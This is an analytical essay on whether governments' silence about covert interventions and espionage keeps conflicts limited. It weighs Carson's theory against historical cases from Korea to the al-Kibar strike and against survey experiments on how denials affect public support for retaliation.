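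American silence was not complete. In April 1953 the UN Command offered a cash reward to any MiG pilot who defected. It broadcast the offer in Russian, though the Soviets jammed the broadcasts, and dropped leaflets to several Soviet regiments. The offer came close to announcing that the Command knew Soviet pilots were flying the MiGs. This matters for Carson's theory because American silence could signal restraint only if the Soviets knew that the Americans knew, and after the broadcasts they could hardly have doubted it.

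Even after the war, the Eisenhower administration was selective about what it disclosed. Returning American prisoners had stories of Russians in North Korea, so the administration could not suppress the subject completely. In December 1953 the American ambassador to the United Nations accused Soviet officers of heading the command of prison camps in which thousands of prisoners had died. He said nothing about the wider Soviet role in the fighting. Soviet veterans began to describe the air war publicly only around 1989.

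The war stayed limited in that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought openly or outside the region. China's intervention in the same war, by contrast, was public. The July 1952 estimate put the number of Chinese troops in Korea at 680,000. China called them volunteers, but Americans knew their country was fighting China. General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, pressed publicly for attacks on Chinese territory, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951.

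Publicity therefore brought the hawkish pressure that Carson describes, but Truman withstood it. He might have found the public harder to restrain if it had known that Soviet pilots were killing Americans. That knowledge might also have made restraint easier, since the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and many voters would have been afraid of fighting it.

### Spain

In the Spanish Civil War (1936–1939), Germany and Italy covertly helped the Nationalists, while the Soviet Union covertly helped the Republicans. Carson found records of German officials tracking the Soviet role and, as Winter-Levy describes, carefully adjusting Germany's own to avoid emboldening hawks in France and Britain. Carson counts Germany among the governments that colluded after detecting a rival's covert intervention.

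Hitler had little to fear from angry German voters, but he did not want hawks in France or Britain to pressure their leaders to enter the war. Secrecy can therefore serve a leader who faces no hawkish pressure at home but worries about such pressure on foreign leaders.

The fighting stayed in Spain, but there were other reasons for that. Dan Reiter suggests in Goddard's roundtable that the intervening powers may not have cared very strongly who won, so they could accept a small role. Hitler's restraint was also temporary, since he invaded Poland five months after the war in Spain ended.

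### Laos and Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the United States fought openly in Vietnam but bombed Laos and Cambodia in secret. The people being bombed knew, so the secrecy was mainly for audiences further away. The Soviet Union covertly helped North Vietnam. Carson reports that American leaders also kept quiet about covert intervention they had detected.

Reiter notes that, half a century later, there is still no official account of the Soviet role that the Americans kept quiet about, and no reliable estimate of how many people the Soviets sent or lost. The Soviets trained North Vietnamese crews to use anti-aircraft missiles, but it is uncertain how often Soviet personnel fired the missiles or flew combat missions themselves. Reiter thinks the Soviets could keep their role small and covert because North Vietnam was fighting well enough without more help.

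The Vietnam War stayed limited only in Carson's sense that the United States did not openly fight the Soviet Union or China. It escalated repeatedly while the major powers kept each other's secrets, growing enormously within Vietnam and spreading into Laos and Cambodia. Secrecy may even have helped it spread, because an American president could bomb Laos without defending the decision to voters.

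### Afghanistan and the open secret

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States began sending aid to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. According to the War on the Rocks review, American officials in the early 1980s were anxious to keep the aid out of public view because they feared that exposing Pakistan's role might provoke a Soviet attack on Pakistan. But the Soviets soon knew about the aid, and so did anyone who followed the news.

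By the mid-1980s, official silence could no longer keep hawks from learning about the war, and some of the keenest hawks knew about the covert aid. Charlie Wilson, a Texas congressman, wanted the Afghans to have weapons that could shoot down Soviet helicopters. In March 1985 President Reagan signed a directive that authorised more sophisticated weapons and changed the aim from harassing the Soviets to forcing them out. His administration still concealed some of its involvement to keep the war from escalating further.

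Pakistan probably benefited most from non-acknowledgment. If the American and Pakistani governments had both announced that Pakistan was arming people to kill Soviet soldiers, Soviet leaders would have had to explain why they tolerated it. As long as the governments admitted nothing, Soviet leaders could fight the resistance inside Afghanistan and respond to the supply route mainly with diplomacy and pressure. They never launched a full-scale attack on Pakistan.

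However, the Soviets had good reasons to avoid that attack whether or not anyone acknowledged the aid. They were already struggling in Afghanistan, and Pakistan was an American ally. Keeping the aid an open secret also did not limit the violence. American aid grew in quantity and quality while remaining officially secret, so non-acknowledgment can at most have helped keep the war inside one country.

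### Iranian weapons in Iraq

After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Iran secretly supplied weapons to Shiite militias that were attacking American troops. The Bush administration knew about Iran's role and at first concealed it, but publicised it in 2007.

This is the only one of these cases in which the victim first kept the secret and then revealed it during the conflict. If the American public had been as hawkish as the theory supposes, news that Iran had helped to kill hundreds of American soldiers should have led to demands to attack Iran. The War on the Rocks review points out that no widespread demand followed, and concludes that elites are often more hawkish than the public. The United States did not go to war with Iran over the weapons.

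The case is evidence against the idea that disclosure reliably traps a leader, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. By 2007 many Americans were tired of the war in Iraq and unlikely to want another in a neighboring country. The administration also chose when to disclose. A government that decides to reveal a secret has presumably concluded that it can accept the consequences, so the disclosures we can observe are likely to be the safer ones. Carson's last chapter, *Conclusion*, treats the case as a sign that his theory still applies after the Cold War, but describes the findings as preliminary.

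### What 12 out of 16 measures

Carson counted an intervention among his 12 out of 16 only if it fit his theory in both outcome and process. The outcome is what governments did about secrecy, such as hiding their own intervention or keeping quiet about another government's. The process is why they did it, so the records also had to show leaders worrying about escalation.

Carson's result therefore shows that fear of escalation often explains why leaders chose silence, but it is much weaker evidence about whether silence worked. A case in which a government hid its pilots because it feared a larger war would support the theory even if the larger war then happened.

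Schuessler, who reports the score, praises Carson for being frank where the evidence is mixed or weak, but does not name the four interventions that didn't fit. China's entry into the Korean War looks hard to fit to the theory, though it may not be one of the four. The severe risk of escalation should have favoured secrecy, but China's military aims required a force too large to hide.

Twelve out of 16 would also be stronger evidence if the interventions were unrelated. They took place in only four wars, and governments in the same war were reacting to each other. If the Soviet Union and the United States both hid some of their actions in Vietnam because neither wanted a nuclear war, that may be closer to one success for the theory than to two. The score also depends on Carson's own reading of the records, and another historian might have classified some cases differently.

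### Would the wars have stayed small anyway?

Schuessler's objection about moderate stakes has some force in these cases. Leaders who care only moderately about a war will prefer not to risk a larger one, so they will tend to both keep quiet and hold back. Silence and restraint would then appear together even if silence had no effect. The War on the Rocks review makes a similar point: less than six months before entering the Korean War, American officials had decided that Korea was not worth a war.

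The debates in Washington in the spring of 1953 show how this could work. Eisenhower's National Security Council considered six ways to continue the Korean War, three of which would have expanded it beyond Korea. Its members, who presumably knew about the Soviet pilots, thought that expansion would probably bring open Soviet intervention and might start a general war. Eisenhower also worried about losing his European allies, and said that many of their people thought a global war would be worse than surrender. He settled for holding the existing line, negotiating, and threatening to use nuclear weapons if the talks failed. The public's ignorance of the Soviet pilots may have made this choice easier, but it can't explain why he and his advisers preferred it.

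Carson would reply that leaders who want a limited war still need a way to keep it limited, and that silence gives them one. That may be right, but testing it would require wars in which leaders feared escalation just as much but the secret came out.

The choice of cases makes such a test harder, because Carson's theory leaves out wars that have already become large. Suppose that rivals kept each other's secrets in 20 wars, that their silence had no effect, and that ten of the wars became large. A researcher who looked only at the other ten would find that restraint followed silence every time. Historians may also overlook cases where silence failed. If a hidden clash leads to open war within a few weeks, they may study it as part of that war and not as a case of secrecy.

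Missing records can bias the count in either direction. If two governments kept a secret perfectly, it would never be counted, so there may be successes that nobody knows about. Reiter expects the evidence to be thinnest for recent interventions, small ones and those by authoritarian governments. As a parallel, he cites a study finding that authoritarian states hide terrorist attacks on their soil so effectively that scholars may underestimate how much democracy reduces terrorism. Carson adds that widely used datasets on war have wrongly recorded who fought and when, because their compilers relied on news reports rather than archives.

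The best evidence for the theory is still what officials wrote before they knew how things would turn out. Davies and Nitze wrote more than 60 years before Carson published the theory, so they were not trying to support it, and they worried about what an angry public might make the government do. They may have been wrong about the public, as the Bush administration's experience in 2007 suggests leaders can be. Their fear was not tested during the war because nobody told Americans about the Soviet pilots.

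## Cases of silence about espionage and a secret strike in peacetime

Stealing a model's weights is espionage, and it would probably happen between countries at peace. Carson's theory does not cover peacetime, so peacetime cases can't refute it, but they can show whether the same logic applies outside war.

A government that catches a spy can have reasons to keep quiet that are unrelated to escalation. An accusation may reveal how the government caught the spy, embarrass the officials who let the spy in, or disrupt talks about something else. A case supports the theory only if there is evidence that someone stayed quiet because publicity might push a leader to retaliate. It isn't an example of escalation control if the government would have kept quiet even with an indifferent public.

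### American spy planes over the Soviet Union

From 1956 to 1960 the CIA flew U-2 aircraft over the Soviet Union to photograph bomber bases, missile ranges and nuclear plants. According to a declassified CIA history of the programme (1992), officials told President Eisenhower before he gave his approval that Soviet radar would probably not track the planes. They also told him that if one crashed, the pilot would not survive and the Soviets would struggle to prove where it had come from.

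Soviet radar detected the first U-2 flights over Soviet territory, on 4 and 5 July 1956, so both governments knew about the overflights almost from the start. The Soviet government at first protested publicly. It sent a protest note on 10 July, and its ambassador told reporters in Washington that American military aircraft had flown over Minsk and other cities, according to The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper. The United States replied that no American "military planes" had been there. This was literally true because the CIA had deliberately made the U-2 a civilian aircraft.

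After that the Soviets were inconsistent. They protested secretly about a U-2 flight in November 1956 but did not protest about several others near their borders that winter. In 1958 they put a captured American spy balloon on display in Moscow for the world's press. When Nikita Khrushchev visited the United States in September 1959, he boasted to Eisenhower about Soviet missiles but did not mention the overflights.

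#### Why each side kept quiet

Eisenhower worried about how the American public would react to the flights, but not about its hawks. In July 1956 he said that Soviet protests were one thing, but "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another". He thought Americans would be shocked to learn that their country had violated international law, and he later added that the rest of the world would see the flights as provocative. His reasons for secrecy therefore fit the older explanation, in which a leader hides an aggressive policy from people who would object to it.

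He also feared that the flights might lead to fighting, or that the Soviets might close off access to Berlin. Keeping the secret from the American public could do little to prevent either, because the Soviet leaders who would make those decisions already knew about the flights.

The CIA history does not explain why the Soviets often stayed silent, but they had an obvious reason to be embarrassed. The U-2 flew at around 70,000 feet, and its photographs showed Soviet fighters climbing towards it and falling away. Each public protest revealed that the Soviet Union could not defend its airspace. A protest could also reveal what Soviet radar had missed. The Soviet protest note of July 1956 described the planes' routes in detail but left out Moscow and Leningrad, where the radar operators had lost track of them.

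Khrushchev may also have wanted to avoid demands for revenge from his generals, which would fit Carson's theory. Showing that he did would require evidence from Soviet records.

#### How Washington interpreted the silence

Carson would expect Soviet silence about the U-2 to signal restraint, but American officials took it to mean that they could keep flying.

Eisenhower stopped the flights after the protest of July 1956. In December 1956 he halted all reconnaissance flights over communist countries after the Soviets protested about Air Force planes over Vladivostok. He stopped the U-2 again in March 1958 after another protest, this time for 16 months. When the Soviets did not complain, supporters used their silence to argue for more flights. In April 1957 Richard Bissell, who ran the programme, pointed out that the Soviets had detected four recent missions without protesting.

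The same thing happened in 1960. Soviet radar tracked a U-2 on 9 April, but the Soviets did not protest, even though they were trying to shoot the planes down. Their silence made Eisenhower more willing to allow another flight. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, later said that the lack of a protest "was virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the plane should have been shot down but that his anti-aircraft crews had been "caught napping".

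#### Secrecy and the missile gap

Accurate intelligence from the secret U-2 flights also slowed one part of the arms race. The Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of its new Bison bombers, but the U-2 found none at the nine long-range bomber bases it photographed in July 1956. Because of those photographs, the White House refused Air Force requests for more B-52s.

But the CIA could not tell most of Congress that its lower estimates of Soviet missiles rested on overflights. Some members suspected that the White House had ordered the low figures to save money. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, faced hostile questions in the Senate in January 1960 because he could not reveal his source. In this case, secrecy kept reassuring news from hawks as well as the alarming news it usually keeps from them.

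#### The shootdown and the Paris summit

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. American officials assumed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was dead, and said that a weather plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev announced the shootdown on 5 May but said nothing about Powers, so that the Americans would commit themselves to their story. The National Archives' *U.S. Note to the Soviet Union* (1960) shows that the U.S. government was still telling Moscow on 6 May that the aircraft belonged to NASA. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had confessed.

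Eisenhower publicly accepted responsibility on 11 May. Five days later, at a long-planned summit in Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped and would not resume, but he refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed.

This part of the case gives Carson some support. Khrushchev had known about the overflights for four years and was still willing to visit the United States and plan a summit. Once they became public, he wanted a public apology, and Eisenhower was unwilling to humiliate himself by giving one. However, Khrushchev chose to publicise the affair and draw it out, so it is hard to argue that publicity trapped him.

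Publicity did not lead to war either. In July 1960 Soviet fighters shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and the two governments argued openly about whether it had been in Soviet airspace, but neither attacked the other over it. In February 1962 they exchanged Powers for Rudolf Abel, a Soviet spy. The overflights of the Soviet Union had continued for four years while the Soviet government knew about them but did not publicize them, and they stopped after Powers was shot down.

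### The W-88 warhead

The W-88 is a compact thermonuclear warhead that the United States puts on submarine-launched missiles. It is about 30 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Arms Control Association, a stranger gave the CIA a classified Chinese document in 1995 containing secret information about the warhead. American officials began to investigate whether China had stolen the design.

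Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* reports that the CIA came to believe the stranger was working for Chinese intelligence rather than defecting. That would mean China had decided, for unknown reasons, to let the United States see what China had. If so, China knew that the Americans knew, and could have tried to interpret their silence. If he was acting on his own, China may not have realised that the United States was keeping quiet about anything.

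#### Did officials sit on it?

The New York Times made the case public in March 1999. Notra Trulock, who had run intelligence at the Department of Energy, then accused officials of suppressing it. He said that in 1998 Elizabeth Moler, the acting energy secretary, had told him not to brief a House committee, because its members would use the information to attack President Clinton's policy towards China. Moler disputed his account.

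If Trulock was right, officials were hiding a rival's theft from hawks, as in Carson's theory, but they did so to protect trade and diplomacy with China and to spare the president a political fight. Trulock did not suggest that they feared a military confrontation. The investigators also had an ordinary reason for secrecy, since an announcement would have warned any spy still working at an American laboratory.

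#### What had China stolen?

A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, approved a classified report on Chinese acquisition of American technology in December 1998 and released a version of it in May 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. The committee said the stolen information gave China design information "on a par with our own".

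American intelligence agencies were more cautious. Their assessment, released in April 1999, found that spying had "probably accelerated" China's development of future nuclear weapons. The introductory note to *The Intelligence Community's Damage Assessment* says that an outside panel, which included former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, agreed. The agencies thought China had more likely used the American designs to inform its own programme than to copy them, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China Spying Systematic, Extensive, Panel Concludes*.

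They also did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints. China could have learned some of what it knew from the press, declassified reports, careless remarks at conferences, or its own research. An official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that "we can't determine how much they got" from espionage.

The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* counts only two warheads, the W-70 and the W-88, for which the United States knew it had lost design information. The Cox committee approved its report unanimously, but two Democratic members, Norman Dicks and John Spratt, complained that the report relied too much on worst-case scenarios, according to the association.

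#### What publicity did

Publicity produced the hawkish anger that the theory predicts, but much of it was directed at Americans. Congress reorganised the management of the nuclear laboratories. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom investigators had suspected of the theft, with mishandling classified files, but never with spying. He spent about nine months in jail before pleading guilty to a single count, and the judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

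The Clinton administration did not retaliate against China on anything like the scale of the accusations, and in November 1999 it completed an agreement on China's entry to the World Trade Organization. Restraint was probably easier because the theft was old and its effects were in doubt. American intelligence thought China had obtained the W-88 information between 1984 and 1988. In April 1999 Clinton said that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. A leader who wants to do little can make that argument when a stolen design has not yet led to many new weapons.

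### Twenty-two million personnel records

In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had copied files from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk, 2022), a RAND study based partly on interviews with former officials, reports that the hackers took 4.2 million personnel files, 21.5 million records from background investigations, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. A foreign intelligence service could use this data to find Americans with access to secrets and look for ways to pressure them.

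American officials concluded that China was almost certainly responsible for the OPM hack, according to The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack* (2015). They said this to reporters anonymously, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, publicly called China the leading suspect. But the Obama administration would not formally accuse China, which denied responsibility. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told NPR that he had a good idea who had done it but that naming the culprit was up to the administration (*In Data Breach, Reluctance to Point the Finger at China*, 2015).

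This was an open secret, but the victim was the one declining to confirm it. Hawks already had enough information to demand a response.

#### The reasons officials gave

SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a reprinted Washington Post story from July 2015, gives the fullest account of the administration's reasoning. Officials said a public case against China might expose how the United States had traced the hackers, which probably involved intercepting foreign officials' communications. They didn't think an accusation would do enough good to justify that risk.

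They also regarded the theft as normal spying. Michael Hayden, who had run both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), said he would have stolen the equivalent Chinese files "in a heartbeat". Punishing China severely would have invited other countries to punish American spies.

Diplomacy probably mattered as well, because President Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington in September. Embarrassment is a less convincing motive, since the public already knew about the breach and blaming a powerful foreign state might have made the agency's poor security look more excusable.

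One official's worry comes closer to escalation control. He asked whether China would "start to indict NSA guys" if the United States indicted Chinese intelligence officers. He was worried about a series of matching reprisals, but he expected the Chinese government to decide for itself whether to retaliate. He did not say that an angry American public would force the president to act.

Another breach in the RAND study is a better example of Carson's mechanism. In 2014, hackers whom officials linked to Russia broke into unclassified networks at the White House and the State Department. Former officials told Hodgson and colleagues that if the United States publicly blamed a state, it would "be under pressure to take action". They were also unsure which responses might cause escalation in cyberspace. The officials were recalling events from seven years earlier, and they again gave America's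 own spying as a reason for restraint. But their accounts show that people inside the government connected public attribution with pressure to retaliate.

#### Quiet retaliation

A senior official told the Post that the United States could punish China for the theft of the personnel records without accusing it publicly. It could impose sanctions for some other stated reason, the official said, then tell China privately that the theft was part of the reason. On 1 August The Washington Times (2015) cited a New York Times report that the administration had decided to retaliate and was looking for a response that would not provoke a counterattack. One official wanted the government to publicize its responses more, so that they would deter others.

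American officials accused China in private meetings. When the officials also said they were considering sanctions for China's wider spying, including its theft of business secrets, Beijing quickly sent a delegation to negotiate, according to Hodgson and colleagues. In September Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would take part in hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. Chinese economic espionage fell markedly for some months, but Chinese hacking increased again from 2016.

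This resembles Kurizaki's model of private threats, in which the target can give in because nobody has humiliated it. China wanted to avoid an embarrassing summit, and the private talks let it make a concession beforehand. But the agreement did not cover spying on government systems, so it would not have prevented China from stealing the personnel records again.

The administration's silence ended gradually and without a crisis. In February 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, listed the theft of the records among China's past operations when he announced charges over another breach. By then, a public accusation was unlikely to create much pressure to respond.

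#### A different rule for companies

The Obama administration was much more willing to publicly blame foreign states for hacking companies. In 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US Steel, Westinghouse and other firms, and later that year it blamed North Korea for a destructive cyberattack on Sony Pictures. Officials treated government files as legitimate targets for foreign spies but considered it unacceptable for a state to steal commercial secrets.

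Labels can therefore affect how strongly people expect a government to respond. *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage*, an article in the CIA's journal, notes that policymakers widely called the personnel breach a "cyber attack" even though intelligence officials had identified it as espionage. An official who wants restraint has reason to prefer the word "espionage".

Model weights belong to companies but could help a foreign military, so American officials could put their theft in either category. If they treated it like the theft from Westinghouse, the personnel case would be a poor basis for predicting whether they would stay quiet.

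### The reactor at al-Kibar

On the night of 5 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. North Korea had helped to build the reactor, which was almost finished (Chachko 2018, *The Al-Kibar Strike*). The strike was an act of force, so it resembles the theft of model weights less than the other cases do, but it is the clearest case of using silence to try to prevent retaliation.

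Both governments knew that Israel had destroyed a Syrian nuclear reactor. Syria announced that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but did not mention a reactor. President Bashar al-Assad later said that the planes had hit an unused military building. Israel neither confirmed nor denied the strike. JTA's *Cleared for publication, IDF now acknowledges it destroyed a Syrian nuclear reactor* (2018) reports that Israel's military censor kept Israeli journalists from covering the strike for more than ten years, although foreign newspapers covered it freely. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, count this kind of silence as an implicit denial.

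#### Giving Assad room not to respond

If Israel had boasted about the raid, Assad would have had to explain to his officers and the Syrian public why he was not retaliating. As long as Israel said nothing, he could pretend it was a minor incident.

George W. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that he had suggested revealing the operation after some time had passed, to isolate Syria. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked for complete secrecy because he feared that publicity would make Assad feel compelled to retaliate. Bush gave a similar reason in April 2008, when he told reporters that early disclosure would have increased the risk of retaliation or a wider confrontation.

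This is much closer to Carson's theory than anything in the W-88 or personnel cases. As with German secrecy in Spain, the leader who kept quiet was thinking about pressure on a foreign leader. The Israeli military's explanation is less clear. In a 2018 statement quoted by DW, it said it had decided not to tell the public about the operation while it prepared for retaliation. That could mean it hoped silence would prevent a Syrian attack, or just that it did not want to reveal its preparations for one.

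#### Would Assad have retaliated anyway?

Assad had his own reasons to keep the secret. Syria had signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and has always denied that the building was a reactor (RFE/RL, 2018). He could not have complained fully about the attack without explaining what Israel had hit. He also had good reason to fear a war with Israel, which Syria would probably have lost.

In April 2008 American officials publicly described the reactor and said that Israel had destroyed it. Syria still did not retaliate. This suggests that Assad might have held back even if Israel had announced the raid at once, but it isn't a clean test, because seven months had passed and Israel still had not acknowledged the raid.

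Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor is a useful comparison because Israel publicly claimed responsibility within about a day. Iraq did not strike back, but it was already fighting a war with Iran, so its restraint shows only that a victim with enough other problems may tolerate even an acknowledged attack.

Israel acknowledged the al-Kibar strike on 21 March 2018. DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* suggests two possible reasons, Olmert's forthcoming memoir and a wish to warn Iran. Assad did not respond publicly at first, according to JCFA's *Bashar Assad's Deafening Silence*. Syria had by then been through seven years of civil war, and an admission about an old raid gave him little new reason to attack.

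### Which cases support the theory?

The table compares the evidence for each motive in the four cases.

| Case | Avoiding pressure to retaliate | Protecting sources or methods | Avoiding embarrassment | Preserving other diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | Possible for the Soviets, but undocumented | Some, since protests revealed what radar could see | Strong for both sides | Strong before the Paris summit |
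| W-88 | Little sign of it | Strong during the investigation | Plausible | Alleged, but disputed |
| Personnel records | Some concern about matching reprisals | Strong | Weak | Likely before Xi's visit |
| Al-Kibar | Strong for Israel | Possible | Strong for Syria | Plausible for the United States, which was negotiating with North Korea |

Al-Kibar supports the theory best. Israel's leader kept quiet because he thought publicity might force Syria to retaliate, and Syria did not retaliate, though the case doesn't show how much the silence contributed. The U-2 affair supports the theory more weakly. Publicity made it harder for the two leaders to compromise in Paris, but the best-documented reasons for their earlier silence were embarrassment and, on Eisenhower's side, fear of public disapproval. The W-88 and personnel cases mostly only resemble what the theory describes, since the American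 government would have had good reasons to keep quiet even if nobody had been calling for retaliation.

Carson expects rivals to collude when the risk of escalation is severe. Israel and Syria could easily have gone to war in 2007, but it is hard to imagine the United States attacking China over stolen personnel files. Governments that spy on each other already accept a good deal of it, so they often show restraint before anyone decides whether to go public. Silence is therefore less necessary to prevent escalation in espionage cases, and it is harder to argue that silence kept the peace.

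The effect of silence also depends on which side keeps it. At al-Kibar the attacker kept quiet, which made it easier for the victim to hold back. A thief who has copied model weights will nearly always keep quiet too, to protect itself. Whether the United States should also keep quiet is a separate decision, and the U-2 flights are the closest precedent for how that could go wrong. The Soviets knew about the intrusions and often said nothing, and the Americans took this as a reason to continue.

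## What survey experiments show about denial and support for retaliation

Leaders tend to deny an attack when they expect the denial to work, so denials may look more calming in historical cases than they are. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read fictional news stories that differ in one detail, such as whether the attacker admits the attack. Researchers then compare how strongly each group wants to hit back.

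Most of these experiments vary the attacker's behaviour or how sure people can be about who was responsible, so they provide more evidence about a thief's denial than about a victim's silence.

### Two sunken tankers

*Denying the Obvious* (2024) describes three experiments on the American public. Participants read that ships had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, sinking two, and that evidence pointed to a particular country. One group then read that the country's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and the other that the minister had denied involvement. The researchers call the denied attack "nominally covert", their term for an open secret.

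Participants rated how strongly they favoured condemning the country, imposing sanctions, carrying out airstrikes, and declaring war and invading. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more support for escalation.

In September 2022, 954 people read that independent observers thought the ships looked Iranian. Another 477 read the same story about Qatar, which has better relations with the United States. In July 2023, 492 people read a version about Iran with much stronger evidence. Crews on several ships had identified the attackers as Iranian, the American government had released satellite images, and foreign intelligence and journalists had provided evidence that Iran's leaders ordered the attack.

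The table gives the effect of a denial, compared with an admission, in points on the 100-point scale. The last three rows are estimates of how much of the effect came through each of three beliefs.

| | Iran | Qatar | Iran, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 954 | 477 | 492 |
| Change in support for escalation | −14 | −20 | About −3, not statistically significant |
| Through doubt about who did it | −4.4 | −12.1 | −5.3 |
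| Through less concern about reputation | −3.0 | −4.7 | −1.7 |
| Through feeling less insulted | −1.4 | −2.0 | −0.8, not statistically significant |

When the evidence against Iran was thin, its denial reduced average support for airstrikes by 22 per cent and for war by 19 per cent. These percentages are falls in the average rating on a five-point scale, not the share of participants who changed sides. Qatar's denial had a larger effect, probably because people found it more believable.

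When the evidence was strong, most of the effect disappeared. The remaining 3 points fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance, and they describe the result as weak evidence that a denial still helps. This experiment best fits the paper's title, because participants in the other two knew only that the ships "looked like" Iranian or Qatari vessels and could reasonably have doubted who was responsible. The strong-evidence experiment used different people ten months later, which may explain part of the drop, but the stronger evidence is the most likely reason.

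Every participant read either a denial or an admission. Admitting to sinking two ships may itself make people angrier, so some of the 14 points could come from the admission angering people rather than the denial calming them. For espionage, comparing a denial with no comment would be more useful, because spies rarely claim credit for a theft. The researchers considered testing an attacker that stays silent but left this for later work. They expected silence to calm people less than a denial would, since people may take it as an admission of guilt.

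#### Doubt, reputation and insult

The researchers had three explanations for why a denial might calm people:

- **Uncertainty.** People who aren't sure who attacked them may not want to risk punishing the wrong country.
- **Reputation.** An open attack looks like a dare, and people may fear that a country which ignores it will invite more attacks. A denied attack looks less like a dare.
- **Insult.** An openly admitted attack can feel humiliating. A denial suggests that the attacker didn't mean to show contempt.

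To compare these, they used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular belief. It combines the denial's effect on the belief with the link between the belief and support for escalation. In the first Iran experiment, for example, the denial made people less certain that Iran was responsible, and people who were less certain supported escalation less. Together these two steps account for about 4.4 of the 14 points.

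Doubt mattered most in all three experiments. Even with strong evidence, enough people doubted Iran's guilt to lower the score by an estimated 5.3 points, more than the denial's total effect. The denial's other effects seem to have raised the score slightly, perhaps because people who saw through the lie were annoyed by it, but that estimate is imprecise and could easily be due to chance.

How the effect divides among the three explanations is less certain than the overall effect. The researchers randomly assigned the denial but could only measure participants' beliefs, and they did so after participants had rated the possible responses. Someone who had just opposed airstrikes might have expressed doubt about Iran's guilt to seem consistent.

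If denials reduce support for retaliation mostly by creating doubt, they calm people mainly by misleading them. In Carson's account of open secrets, by contrast, a denial signals restraint even to people who know it is false. The reputation result fits his account better. It was smaller, but it was statistically significant in all three experiments.

Hawks are especially important in Carson's theory, so it matters whether denials calm them too. *Denying the Obvious* checked whether the effect depended on how hawkish participants were and found no consistent difference. This mildly supports the theory, though experiments with about 500 people can easily miss differences between subgroups.

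### An explosion in Poland

Pischedda and Cheon, in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, describe an experiment in which a denial made no clear difference to support for escalation. In May 2022 they asked 854 American residents to read about a fictional explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was used to send weapons to Ukraine. In the scenario, President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the shipments continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but could not rule out an accident.

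Some participants read that Russia claimed responsibility, and others read that Russia denied it. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for an airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine or for war against Russian forces there.

This result is more surprising because the base might have blown up by accident, which should make a denial easier to believe, while an admission rules an accident out. The choice of responses doesn't explain the difference from the tanker experiments either, because Iran's denial in those experiments reduced support for airstrikes and war proportionally more than support for the other options.

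The attacker's identity is a more likely explanation. Three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, many Americans had probably made up their minds about Putin. He had also threatened NATO in advance, so the explosion looked like a challenge whether or not he admitted causing it. And Russia has nuclear weapons. The tanker research predicted that denials would matter less against a stronger attacker, because many people would think escalation too dangerous with or without a denial. In these respects, China is more like Russia than like Iran or Qatar.

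Pischedda and Cheon suggest that anger may also make people confident about who attacked them even when the evidence is poor. Their example is the sinking of the American warship Maine in Cuba in 1898, after which Americans called for war with Spain although it was unclear whether Spain was involved.

The two studies' results may conflict less than they seem to. The margins of error in *Denying the Obvious* imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If answers varied as much in the Polish scenario, an experiment with 854 people would almost certainly have detected a 14-point effect, but it would have missed a 3-point effect roughly half the time. The Polish result therefore counts against a large effect in a case like Russia's but is compatible with the small effect that remained when Iran denied an attack despite strong evidence.

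Pischedda and Cheon also found that people were less willing to give in to Russia's demands when Russia denied the attack. Denial therefore has a drawback for a government that wants to coerce its victim, but this matters little to a thief, who usually isn't demanding anything.

### How sure people are, and how soon

A victim's government can influence how confident the public is about who was responsible. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied four features of a fictional attack: whether it was physical or cyber, how much harm it did, how soon the victim discovered it, and how certain the attribution was. Late discovery and uncertain attribution reduced public support for retaliation. The amount of harm made little difference, and support was high throughout.

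Participants' only information was a short statement from their own government, and the accused state did not respond. This makes the experiment unusually relevant to the victim's choices. A government that wants to avoid retaliating could announce an attack but understate its confidence about who was responsible. The Obama administration did something similar over the stolen personnel records.

The result on timing is harder to apply to secrecy. People may see little point in punishing a year-old attack that their government has only just discovered. They may react quite differently if the government discovered it at once and hid it for a year, because they then have a reason to be angry with their own leaders.

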